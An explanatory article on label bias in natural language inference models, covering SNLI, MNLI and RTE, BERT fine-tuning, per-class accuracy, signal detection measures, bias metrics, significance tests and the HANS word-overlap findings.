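# Label bias in natural language inference models, and how to tell it from dataset and preprocessing effects

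## What is an NLI model, and what does it mean for it to favour one label?

Natural language inference (NLI), also known as recognising textual entailment, is the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. An NLI model takes a premise, which is assumed to be true, and a hypothesis, and outputs one of three labels. Entailment means that the hypothesis is true if the premise is, contradiction means that it is false if the premise is true, and neutral means that the premise does not settle whether it is true. Many NLI models output one label, most famously entailment, more often than it occurs among the true labels in the data. This tendency is called label bias, a term unrelated to social bias.

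In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave annotators an example that covers all three labels. The premise is the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field."

| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | Entailment |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Neutral |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradiction |

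Entailment here is looser than in logic, since the standard is what an ordinary reader would conclude. Contradiction depends on a convention about whether the two sentences describe the same thing. Bowman and colleagues point out that a boat sinking in the Pacific and a boat sinking in the Atlantic contradict each other only if both sentences are about the same boat. If there may be two boats, the right label is neutral. They addressed this by having the premise and hypothesis describe the same photo. A model trained under one convention and tested under another may seem to overuse a label when it is only applying the convention it was trained on.

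NLI used to be a standard test of language understanding, but it has lost that role. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) looked through the papers announcing large language models and found an NLI score only in the one for GPT-3. NLI models are still used as parts of other systems, such as fact checkers. The system in *R2VC* (2026) uses an off-the-shelf NLI model to score each claim against every retrieved passage, as a check on a text generator's verdict. NLI models are also used for zero-shot classification, which means sorting texts into categories without any labelled examples of those categories. The text serves as the premise and each candidate category becomes a hypothesis, such as "This text is about sport" (Aarab, 2026, *BTZSC*). In Aarab's comparison of 38 models on 22 datasets, rerankers (models built to sort search results) did better than NLI models,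 but the widely used zero-shot tool in Hugging Face's software library still uses an NLI model.

### SNLI, MNLI and RTE

SNLI, the corpus that Bowman and colleagues built, has 570,152 pairs. About 2,500 crowdworkers saw photo captions, without the photos, and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. Every premise therefore came with one hypothesis per label, "forcing the data to be balanced". For about a tenth of the pairs, four more people then chose a label, and any label with at least three of the five votes became the gold label, which is treated as correct. The gold label matched the one the writer intended in 91.2% of these pairs. About 2% had no majority and so no gold label. Agreement was weakest on neutral, with a Fleiss's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.60, against 0.72 for entailment and 0.77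 for contradiction. So some of a model's errors involving neutral are on pairs that people also disagree about.

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) repeated the procedure on ten genres of English, from telephone conversations to government reports. The resulting corpus, MNLI, has 433,000 pairs. Five of the genres occur only in the development and test data, so models can also be tested on kinds of text they were not trained on.

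The labels in both corpora are close to balanced. With perfect balance, always giving the most frequent label would score 33.3%. It scores 34.3% on the SNLI test set, and on MNLI it scores 36.5% for genres seen in training and 35.6% for genres not seen in training. A model that outputs entailment for half of the MNLI test items is therefore giving that label too often, whatever its overall accuracy. The hypotheses may still be worded differently for each label, because people wrote them to fit a given label. A later section covers this.

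Some datasets have only two labels. The best known is RTE, which Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built from four of the annual textual entailment challenges for *GLUE*, a suite of language tasks. It is small, with about 2,500 training items and 3,000 test items. Where the original challenge had three labels, they merged neutral and contradiction into "not entailment". RTE is still nearly balanced, but merging can leave one label much more common than the other. When Bowman and colleagues merged SNLI's labels the same way, a program that always answered "not entailment" would have been right 66% of the time.

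### From a pair of texts to a label

Most models in this literature follow the design of BERT, a language model from Google (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). The software splits the premise and hypothesis into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (30,000 entries in BERT). It joins the two texts into one sequence, with a classification token at the front and a separator token between them. Each token becomes a vector that also encodes its position and which of the two texts it belongs to.

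These vectors pass through the encoder, which has 24 layers in the larger version of BERT. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using all the other tokens, so words in the premise and hypothesis can affect each other's vectors. The final vector at the classification token, called C, represents the whole pair and has 1,024 numbers in this version.

The classification layer is a matrix W with one row of weights per label. Multiplying C by each row gives a score for each label, to which most implementations add a constant. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 2 for neutral, 1 for entailment and 0 for contradiction become 67%, 24% and 9%. The model predicts the label with the highest probability, so it labels this pair neutral.

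The network's final output is a number, 0, 1 or 2, and a table called the label mapping determines which label each number stands for. This step is easy to overlook, but with the wrong table even a good model will give wrong labels.

The weights come from two rounds of training. In pretraining, BERT learned to fill in masked words and to tell whether one passage followed another, using about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia and no NLI labels. The classification layer is added afterwards with random weights, 3,072 of them for three labels, compared with some 340 million in the rest of the model. In the second round, fine-tuning, the training program feeds in labelled pairs and computes a loss for each, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right label. It then adjusts all the weights a little, in both the encoder and the new layer, to reduce that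 loss. Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned for three passes through the training data.

This recipe is still in use. For the shared task described in *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026), the organisers took DeBERTa, a later encoder already fine-tuned on several NLI datasets, and fine-tuned it again on 488,018 examples of claims paired with evidence. The labels were "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information", which correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral.

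### Three forms of label bias

The simplest sign of label bias is a gap between a label's predicted share, the fraction of items to which the model assigns it, and its true share, the fraction for which it is correct. Very different faults can produce the same gap.

A **constant preference** pushes the model towards the same label whatever the input. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, a study of large language models, use "label bias" in this narrower sense. Suppose the model adds 1.5 to the entailment score of every pair. In the pair above, with neutral at 2 and entailment at 1, entailment now has the higher score, 2.5 to 2. A pair with neutral at 4 and entailment at 1 stays neutral. The push changes the answer only when the original scores were close, so its effect on the share of each predicted label depends on how many such items there are. Average probabilities can understate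 this effect, as Reif and Schwartz point out. A model that gives two labels 55% and 45% probability on average looks only slightly biased, but if the split is the same on every item, it always predicts the first label.

A model may also rely on a **shortcut**, a surface feature of the text that it uses in place of the inference, and then the label it favours changes with that feature. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) gives a clear example from fact checking. The researchers trained versions of one model that differed only in how the "not enough information" examples were made. The version whose examples always paired a claim with unrelated evidence was almost perfect on test items made the same way. On 54 harder items, where the evidence was on topic but human judges had found it insufficient, it gave the right label only 22% of the time and answered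 "support" 57% of the time. A version trained on closely related but insufficient evidence gave the right label on 69% of the same items.

The first of these models had apparently learned to use "not enough information" for off-topic evidence and rarely used that label otherwise, so it would be misleading to say that it simply favours "support". On a test set that mixed off-topic and relevant evidence, its errors could partly cancel out, and the predicted share of each label might look quite normal. In NLI proper, the best-studied shortcut is word overlap, the fraction of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. HANS is the standard test set for this shortcut.

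Fine-tuning sometimes fails, and the finished model gives every input the same label. Bui and Wang (2026), in *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications*, call this a collapsed state. They distinguish it from a degenerate solution, where the predictions vary but are poor. Whether a run collapses can depend on the random seed alone, which sets the new layer's starting weights and the order of the training examples. With ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large, a successor of BERT, they report an average accuracy of 76% on RTE and a standard deviation of 15 points. In a collapsed model trained on another two-label task, they found that the vectors at the classification token had become nearly identical for all inputs, so the classification layer had almost no information to distinguish them.

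In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) count a run as failed if it is no more accurate than always giving the more common label, which scores 53% on RTE. Over 25 seeds, the standard recipe for the larger BERT averaged 50.9%, below that baseline. In the failed runs they examined, the training loss stayed near 0.69, the value for a model that gives each of two labels a probability of one half, and the training signal had nearly vanished in the lower layers. They traced the failures to the optimisation rather than to the small size of the dataset as such. On three other tasks, cutting the training data to 1,000 examples produced many more failures, but nearly all of these went away when training ran for the original number of steps.

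A collapsed model can still assign high probability to its predictions. In *An Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Transformer Framework for Health Misinformation Verification* (2026), a DeBERTa model predicted the majority class for the entire test set with high probability. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the RTE result, because a model that ignores its input gets the lowest loss by outputting the label frequencies of the training data. Those frequencies are close to one half each on RTE, while the health dataset was very small and unbalanced.

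### Three places a skew can come from

All three forms are faults of the model, but lopsided results can also come from the dataset or from the code that prepares the data for the model.

The dataset may contain more of one label. GLUE includes a hand-made diagnostic set that is 42% entailment, 35% neutral and 23% contradiction, so a model that outputs entailment for 42% of it has the right proportion. The way people wrote or selected the items can also cause problems, which are harder to see. The experiment by Qiu and colleagues is also an example of this, because the model learned its shortcut from the way the training data was constructed.

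The code loads the files, converts the labels, joins the texts and compares the model's predictions with the gold labels. A mistake in any of these steps, such as a label mapping in the wrong order, can make a sound model look heavily biased.

The right repair depends on the cause. A biased model needs retraining or an adjustment to its scores, while a skewed dataset needs different items or a fairer measure. If the code is at fault, adjusting the model leaves the original error in place and adds another.

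A preference for one label also affects systems built on the NLI model. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes a hallucination detector that splits a generated text into claims and compares each claim with up to 31 chunks of the source document. A claim's score is the highest entailment probability from any chunk minus the highest contradiction probability from any chunk, and a single claim scoring zero or below is enough to flag the whole text. An NLI model that favours contradiction can cause a false alarm at any of these comparisons, and one that favours entailment will let invented claims through. A constant preference does less harm in zero-shot classification. If the categories are ranked by entailment score, a constant push towards entailment raises every score and leaves the order unchanged.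 A word-overlap shortcut does change the order, because it favours categories whose names appear in the text.

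## How does accuracy per class reveal a preference that overall accuracy hides?

Overall accuracy is the share of items the model labels correctly, so it doesn't show which labels the model gave when it was wrong. A confusion matrix does, with a row for each true label and a column for each predicted label. Each cell gives the number of items with that combination. The matrix below is for an invented model on an invented test of 900 items, 300 for each label.

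| True label | Predicted entailment | Predicted neutral | Predicted contradiction | Per-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 285 | 12 | 3 | 95% |
| Neutral | 105 | 180 | 15 | 60% |
| Contradiction | 60 | 30 | 210 | 70% |
| **Total predicted** | 450 | 222 | 228 | |
| **Predicted share** | 50% | 24.7% | 25.3% | |
| **Precision** | 63.3% | 81.1% | 92.1% | |

The 675 right answers lie on the diagonal, so the overall accuracy is 75%. A model with 225 right answers in each row would also score 75%, and it would not necessarily favour any label.

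Each row gives the per-class accuracy for one label. The model gets 285 of the 300 entailment items right, or 95%. Each column gives a label's share of the predictions and its precision, the fraction of those predictions that are correct. The model predicts entailment for half of the items when only a third have that label, and 165 of its 450 entailment predictions are wrong. An overused label typically has high per-class accuracy and low precision, while an underused one has the reverse, as contradiction does here with 70% accuracy and 92% precision.

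Balanced accuracy is the average of the per-class accuracies. Here it equals the overall accuracy of 75% because the three rows are the same size. If 60% of the test items were neutral and 20% had each of the other labels, the model's overall accuracy would fall to 69% and its precision on entailment to 43%, even though it treated each kind of item exactly as before. Balanced accuracy would stay at 75%. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, proves that balanced accuracy stays the same under any change in the label mix, and that a classifier that guesses without looking at the input scores one divided by the number of labels. The popular macro F1 score, which combines precision and per-class accuracy for each label and then averages over labels, does change with the label mix.

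Balanced accuracy is also a single number, and it can hide a preference just as overall accuracy can. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of whether language models call a software tool when they should. Two models had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool, even where it was needed, while the other called it on most examples, including many where it was not needed.

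### Where the predicted share comes from

The predicted share of a label follows exactly from the rows of the matrix and the label mix:

predicted share of label k = sum over true labels j of (share of j) × (rate at which the model calls j items k)

In the example, the model predicts entailment at rates of 95%, 35% and 20% for the three true labels. Each true label makes up a third of the test, so entailment's share of the predictions is (0.95 + 0.35 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.50.

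The gap between a label's predicted and true share depends on both the model's rates for each class and the mix of labels in the test set. Suppose that a fraction p of the items are entailment and the rest are half neutral and half contradiction. The model's predicted share of entailment is then 0.95p + 0.275(1 − p), which equals p when p is about 85%. On a test set with that much entailment, the predicted share would match the true share, but the model would still label more than a quarter of the neutral and contradiction items as entailment.

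High accuracy on one class proves nothing by itself, since a program that always answers "entailment" gets 100% of the entailment items right. Even a full set of per-class accuracies can mislead when there are three labels. A second model could also score 95%, 60% and 70% but mainly confuse neutral with contradiction. Suppose it labels 111 neutral items as contradiction and 84 contradictions as neutral, and labels only 15 of the 600 non-entailment items as entailment. Since it also misses 15 entailment items, it outputs entailment for exactly 300 of the 900 items. It therefore has no surplus of entailment labels, and only the off-diagonal cells of the confusion matrix distinguish it from the first model.

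Label merging, which scores neutral and contradiction together as non-entailment, makes this difference visible in the accuracies. The model that overuses entailment gets 72.5% of the merged class right, and the one that confuses neutral with contradiction gets 97.5%. Merging hides any preference between neutral and contradiction, so it is only suitable for questions about entailment.

### Sensitivity and response bias

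A model may score low on non-entailment items because it cannot tell them from entailment items, or because it can but answers "entailment" on too little evidence. Signal detection theory, which comes from research on human perception, separates these two causes.

Signal detection theory assumes that the model gives each item a score for entailment and answers "entailment" when the score is above a threshold. The scores of entailment items form one bell curve, and those of non-entailment items form another, usually lower. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Response bias, or the criterion c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres.

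Two rates are enough to estimate both. The hit rate H is the fraction of entailment items that the model calls entailment, and the false-alarm rate F is the fraction of non-entailment items that it calls entailment. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.975) is 1.96. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

With entailment as the signal, a negative c means that the threshold is too low and the model answers "entailment" too readily.

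*Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) reports that a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI scored 98.5% on HANS+, the entailment half of HANS, and 29.3% on HANS−, the non-entailment half. The hit rate is therefore 0.985, and the false-alarm rate, the share of HANS− that the model got wrong, is 1 − 0.293 = 0.707. These give z(H) = 2.17 and z(F) = 0.54, so d′ is about 1.63 and c is about −1.36.

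A neutral threshold would lie midway between the two centres, half of d′ from each. About 79% of each bell curve would then fall on the correct side, so accuracy would be about 79% instead of the observed 64%. Of the 36 points that the model loses on HANS, about 15 come from the position of the threshold and 21 from difficulty in telling the two kinds of item apart.

These values are rough estimates calculated from the published accuracies. Rajaee and colleagues do not report them. The function z is very steep near 1, so small changes in a near-perfect hit rate change the estimates a lot. Rajaee and colleagues give a spread of 1.2 points for HANS+ over three random seeds. Moving H up or down by that much gives a d′ between 1.4 and 2.2 and an accuracy at a neutral threshold between 76% and 86%. The criterion stays strongly negative throughout this range.

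The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this assumption for three language models answering factual questions, using the probability of the answer as the score. The widths differed in all 42 conditions, and for the two instruction-tuned models at a standard setting, the estimated ratio of the widths was about 0.6. If BERT's non-entailment curve were 0.6 times as wide as its entailment curve, the best threshold would give about 88% accuracy on HANS, a gain of 24 points. If the entailment curve were the narrower one by the same ratio, the best threshold would give about 70%, a gain of 6 points.

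Anyone who has the model's scores as well as its labels can estimate sensitivity without relying on a single threshold. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen entailment item scores higher than a randomly chosen non-entailment item. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how language models recognise AI-written text, converts the AUC to d′ as √2 × z(AUC) and uses the model's actual threshold only to calculate c.

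Hit or false-alarm rates of exactly 0 or 1 need a correction because their z is infinite. The standard correction, described in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds 0.5 to the count of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of items. A model that gets all of 300 entailment items right then has a hit rate of 300.5/301 and a z of about 2.9. If it got all of 3,000 items right, z would be about 3.6. A difference in d′ between two near-perfect models may therefore reflect only the size of the test.

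With three labels, one label can serve as the signal and the other two together as the noise. The invented model that overuses entailment has an H of 0.95 and an F of 0.275, so its c is −0.52. The invented model that confuses neutral with contradiction has the same H but an F of 0.025, so its c is +0.16, which indicates a slight reluctance to answer "entailment".

Dong and colleagues point out that on a benchmark with two labels, c depends on the mix of examples, so values from different benchmarks are not comparable. HANS contains only pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, so a c of −1.36 there could come from either a constant preference for entailment or a word-overlap shortcut.

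### The published measures of label bias

Researchers have also proposed measures that express a model's skew as a single number, however many labels the model has. Some use the predicted labels, some use the per-class accuracies, and others use the output probabilities.

**Prediction bias** compares the label the model predicts most often with the one it predicts least often. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Pathologies of Pre-trained Language Models in Few-shot Fine-tuning*, define it as

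PB = | (T₁ − T₂) / (T₁ + T₂) − (D₁ − D₂) / (D₁ + D₂) |

where T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of predictions of those two labels and D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of items that truly have them. For the model in the opening table, T₁ is 450 and T₂ is 222, while D₁ and D₂ are equal, so PB is 228/672 = 0.34. It can reach 2 on unbalanced data, but on balanced data its maximum is 1. Chen and colleagues describe that maximum as the case where every prediction is the same label. In fact the formula gives 1 as soon as the model never uses one of the labels, however it divides its predictions between the others.

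**Total variation distance** (TVD) uses all the labels. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) defines it as half the sum, over all labels, of the absolute difference between true share and predicted share. For the opening table, that is half of (0.167 + 0.087 + 0.080), or 0.17, which means that 150 of the 900 predictions would have to change for the predicted label totals to match the true ones. With three balanced labels, the maximum is two thirds, for a model that always gives the same answer, and a model that drops one label without underusing either of the others gets one third. *RBCorr* reports a TVD of one third on SNLI for a prompted Llama model that never answered "contradiction".

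**Relative standard deviation** (RSD) measures how unequal the per-class accuracies are. Reif and Schwartz borrowed it from research on fairness. They subtract the overall accuracy from each per-class accuracy, average the squares of the differences, take the square root, and divide by the overall accuracy. In the opening table, differences of +20, −15 and −5 points give an RSD of 0.20. RSD does not depend on which wrong label a model predicts, so it is the same for the model that confuses neutral with contradiction. It also rises if one class is simply harder than the others.

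The table compares these measures for five invented models on the same 900 items. The model that never predicts contradiction gets every entailment and neutral item right and splits the contradiction items evenly between those two labels. For random guessing, the table gives the values expected on a very large test.

| Model | Accuracy | Predicted share of entailment | PB | TVD | RSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
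| Overuses entailment | 75% | 50% | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Confuses neutral with contradiction | 75% | 33% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Never predicts contradiction | 67% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Always predicts entailment | 33% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| Guesses at random | 33% | 33% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three measures are zero for random guessing, so they mean little without an accuracy next to them. None of them shows which label the model favours, so finding that out requires the share of predictions each label receives.

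**BiasScore**, also from Reif and Schwartz, uses the model's probabilities instead of its final labels. They run the model on a small set of labelled examples, 32 per task in their study. For the examples of each true label, they average the probability the model gives to every possible label. They then average these results across the true labels, so that an uneven sample does not distort the score. BiasScore is the total variation distance between the final averages and a uniform distribution. An earlier measure compared the model's outputs on placeholder texts such as "N/A" with its outputs on random words. Reif and Schwartz replaced it because some corrections for label bias use the same placeholder texts, so the measure cannot show how much bias remains after those corrections.

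The two-label model from the previous section, which always gives probabilities of 55% and 45%, has a BiasScore of only 0.05, but its TVD on balanced data is 0.5 and its RSD is 1. Conversely, a model whose average probabilities lean towards one label may have equal per-class accuracies because the test items are easy, and Reif and Schwartz warn that the lean could affect its answers on harder items. In their experiments with prompted models, instruction tuning lowered RSD but often raised BiasScore, and they recommend reporting both.

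All of these measures can miss a shortcut if its errors cancel out, as they could for the fact-checking model in the previous section. To detect such a shortcut, one can split the test set by the suspected feature, such as word overlap, and compute a confusion matrix for each part.

### Putting an interval on a skew

A skew on a small test may be due to chance. The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary from one test sample to another. A program draws 900 items at random from the original 900 with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It computes the gap between a label's predicted and true shares in this sample, then repeats the process a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of these gaps form the 95% confidence interval. In the opening table, the predicted share of entailment is 16.7 points too high, and the interval runs from about 14 to 19 points.

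This signed gap is better to bootstrap than TVD or RSD. TVD and RSD cannot be negative, so chance variation pushes them above zero even for an unbiased model, and a bootstrap interval for either one that excludes zero is not evidence of bias.

The simple bootstrap also fails for per-class accuracies close to 100%, which are common when a model favours a label. If a model gets all 300 entailment items right, every resample will be perfect and the interval will have no width. In simulations, Anglin (2026), *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found that the simple bootstrap and the textbook formula were the least accurate of the methods tested. The Wilson interval, which in effect adds about two right and two wrong answers, was better. For 300 right out of 300, it runs from 98.7% to 100%. The intervals differ more in small samples. At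 an accuracy of 88% on 30 items, Anglin's textbook interval is 76% to 99.6% and the Wilson interval is 72% to 95.5%.

All of these methods treat the items as independent, but NLI items often are not. Each SNLI premise comes with three hypotheses, and HANS items come from a limited number of sentence patterns. A model that fails on one item from a pattern will probably fail on others. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) deals with the same problem in a test where each scientific paper contains several planted errors. Its bootstrap resamples whole papers and recomputes the detection rate 5,000 times. For NLI, the bootstrap would resample whole premises or whole HANS patterns. A hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the items within each group. Anglin found it more accurate when groups were of moderate size but too cautious when they held only a few texts, so it would be a poor fit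 for SNLI's groups of three.

An interval computed from test items alone applies only to one trained model. A claim about BERT in general, or about a way of fine-tuning it, must also account for the random seed. BERT's accuracy of 29.3% on HANS− is an average over three seeds, with a spread of 4.6 points. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 versions of BERT that differ only in their pretraining seed, along with a method called the Multi-Bootstrap. Each time it resamples, the method draws both seeds and test items with replacement and averages the result over the drawn seeds, but three seeds are very few to resample from.

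### Testing whether the label totals differ

The Stuart–Maxwell test checks whether the model predicts each label as often as the annotators assigned it. An ordinary chi-squared test would be wrong here because it assumes independent samples, and the annotators and the model label the same items. *Neurosurgical literature classification* used the Stuart–Maxwell test for this purpose when comparing three automated classifiers with labels from trainee surgeons.

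For three labels, Sun and Yang (2008), in *Generalized McNemar's Test for Homogeneity of the Marginal Distributions*, give a formula that needs only a calculator. Let d_E, d_N and d_C be the predicted total minus the true total for entailment, neutral and contradiction. Let m_EN be the average of the two cells where the model confuses entailment with neutral, in either direction, and likewise for m_EC and m_NC. The statistic is

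χ² = (m_NC d_E² + m_EC d_N² + m_EN d_C²) / [2 (m_EN m_NC + m_EN m_EC + m_EC m_NC)]

In the opening table, the differences are +150, −78 and −72, and the averages are m_EN = 58.5, m_EC = 31.5 and m_NC = 22.5, which gives a statistic of 129.4. If the totals differed only by chance, the statistic would exceed 5.99 5% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation. For the model that confuses neutral with contradiction, the statistic is 3.87, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large 14% of the time.

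With two labels, the test reduces to McNemar's test, which can also check one label against the rest. It squares the difference between the counts of the two kinds of error and divides by their sum. The first model wrongly predicts entailment 165 times and misses it 15 times, so the statistic is 150²/180 = 125, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The second model makes 15 errors of each kind, so its statistic is zero.

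A model's errors can be lopsided even when it predicts each label the correct number of times. For example, it could mislabel 50 entailment items as neutral, 50 neutral items as contradiction and 50 contradiction items as entailment, and the totals would still be correct. Bowker's test of symmetry would detect this because it compares each pair of opposite cells of the confusion matrix. Stata's *symmetry* command reports this test alongside the Stuart–Maxwell test.

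Statistical significance is a poor measure of the size of a skew. If the model that confuses neutral with contradiction had the same error rates on 9,000 items, its statistic would be ten times as large (38.7) and highly significant, but its TVD would still be 0.03.

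## When do fine-tuned models prefer entailment, and when does the preference reverse?

The best-known evidence that NLI models overuse entailment comes from HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built it to find out whether models with high scores on MNLI had learned to compare meanings or only words.

### The HANS study

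McCoy and colleagues suspected that models were using three heuristics, rules of thumb that often give the right label but are not valid inferences. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words, so "The doctor was paid by the actor" would wrongly entail "The doctor paid the actor". Under the subsequence heuristic, a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". Under the constituent heuristic, a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept". Every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence is a case of lexical overlap.

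Each heuristic has ten sentence templates, five where the heuristic gives the right label and five where it gives the wrong one. A program filled each of the 30 templates with 1,000 sets of words, which made 30,000 items, half of them entailment. The nouns and verbs fit together in any combination, so a model could not use a hypothesis's plausibility to predict the label. Every verb appeared at least 50 times in the MNLI training data in the constructions the test required.

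The study compared four models trained on MNLI. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) matches words between the two texts and ignores their order. ESIM reads each text as a sequence, SPINN works from a parse tree, and the fourth is the base version of BERT. Because HANS has only two labels, the study counted predictions of both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment.

| Model | MNLI | HANS+, range over heuristics | HANS−, lexical overlap | HANS−, subsequence | HANS−, constituent |
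|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Random guessing between the two labels would score 50% on each half, but nine of the twelve scores on HANS− are below 10%. In those nine cases, the model chose the same wrong label almost every time rather than guessing.

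BERT's few successes on HANS− came from particular templates. It got 39% right on conjunctions, where "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" does not entail "The presidents saw the tourists". It got 0% right on subject–object swaps, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". In conditional sentences, it correctly labelled the clause after "if" or "unless" as not entailed about half the time, but it never did so for the main clause.

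BERT's 39% accuracy on non-entailed conjunctions is less impressive when compared with its results on the matching entailed ones. It correctly labeled only 77% of those as entailment, compared with 98% or more for every other entailment template, and it gave the same label to 61% of the non-entailed conjunctions. Part of its success on the non-entailed conjunctions came from using the entailment label less often for this kind of sentence, whether or not the hypothesis followed.

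Item difficulty does not explain the models' imbalance, because people did about equally well on both labels. McCoy and colleagues tested 95 crowdworkers, who got 75% of the entailment items and 77% of the non-entailment items (HANS−) right. Three linguists averaged 97%. HANS as a whole is harder for crowdworkers than MNLI, on which people from the same pool score 92%.

The researchers kept these 95 participants after discarding 105 others who had failed at least one of ten very easy control items. In some of those controls, the hypothesis was the premise with a "not" added, so the screening would have removed anyone who always answered "entailment". It would not have removed people who relied on word overlap, because the negated hypotheses contained words missing from the premise. The even split is therefore good evidence that the remaining participants did not use the overlap heuristic.

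### How the preference changes with word overlap

BERT answered "entailment" for about 93% of HANS. On MNLI, it could have done so for no more than about half of the items, since about a third are entailment and only 16% of its answers were wrong. This suggests that the preference depends on the input, though a constant bias toward entailment could produce the same difference if HANS has more items on which the model's label scores are close. Distinguishing these explanations requires pairs with less than full word overlap, which HANS lacks.

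Rajaee and colleagues tested the rest of the word-overlap range. They ran BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MNLI on all of SNLI, and sorted the pairs into seven groups by overlap. As with HANS, they merged neutral and contradiction. The table gives the accuracy on each true label and BERT's criterion c, calculated from these accuracies. Negative values of c mean a lean towards entailment.

| Word overlap | BERT, entailment | BERT, non-entailment | BERT, c | RoBERTa, entailment | RoBERTa, non-entailment |
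|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7% | 13.3% | −1.93 | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 0.8 to under 1 | 92.9% | 83.0% | −0.26 | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 85.2% | 86.2% | +0.02 | 91.5% | 84.5% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 74.2% | 91.9% | +0.37 | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 64.5% | 95.1% | +0.64 | 78.5% | 93.8% |
| Above 0, under 0.2 | 55.5% | 96.7% | +0.85 | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% | +0.69 | 77.2% | 93.6% |

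At full word overlap, both models show the strong preference for entailment seen in HANS. At low overlap they favour non-entailment, which Rajaee and colleagues call the reverse bias. When the premise and hypothesis share no words, BERT misses more than a third of the entailed pairs, a group that includes examples as simple as "A couple sits in the grass" and "People are outside".

BERT distinguishes entailment from non-entailment about equally well at both ends of the overlap range. Its sensitivity d′ stays between about 1.6 and 2.4 across the seven groups, while its criterion c changes much more. Some of its reluctance to predict entailment at low overlap may come from merging neutral and contradiction into one label, since a model that picked among the three labels at random would have a c of +0.43 after merging. BERT's c is higher than that in all three groups with overlap below 0.4.

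These results mean that the label a model appears to favour depends on the test items. On a balanced test made only of full-overlap pairs, this BERT model would answer "entailment" 93% of the time. If every pair had some overlap but less than 0.2, it would do so 29% of the time. Using only one of these tests would lead to the opposite conclusion about the model's bias from using only the other. Much of what researchers have called an entailment bias is therefore a shortcut, and no single test set can establish a constant preference. A small constant preference could exist as well, but finding it would require comparing pairs across the whole range of overlap.

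The switch to entailment is also more abrupt than the phrase "word-overlap bias" suggests. BERT classifies 83% of non-entailment pairs correctly just below full overlap, but only 13% at full overlap. One pair just below full overlap changes only "two men in wheelchairs" to "two women in wheelchairs". A new word like this is often direct evidence of a mismatch. When every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, the model has to use word order and grammar instead. The models may therefore be detecting words that don't fit and predicting entailment when there are none, rather than responding to the amount of overlap. That would explain the jump at full overlap, but not the steady fall in entailment accuracy as overlap decreases further.

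The evidence is stronger for full overlap than for low overlap. Rajaee and colleagues warn that SNLI contains labelling errors, especially in rare groups such as non-entailed pairs with full overlap. HANS avoids this problem because its labels follow from its templates, and it supports the finding for that group. No comparable test set existed for low overlap, and Rajaee and colleagues called for one. Low-overlap entailment also tends to require knowledge of synonyms or of the world, so some of the missed items may just be hard.

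Experiments that change the overlap while keeping the label help with this problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (Delbari and Pilehvar, 2025) reports results on the Stress Test, an older benchmark that includes MNLI pairs with the words "and true is true" added to the hypothesis. The addition lowers the overlap but does not affect whether the hypothesis follows. BERT's accuracy dropped from 84% to 59%, and RoBERTa's from 87% to 63%. The odd phrase alone probably does not explain the drop, because adding it five times to the premise instead lowered each model's accuracy by only about two points. These are overall accuracies, so they do not show which label the models switched to.

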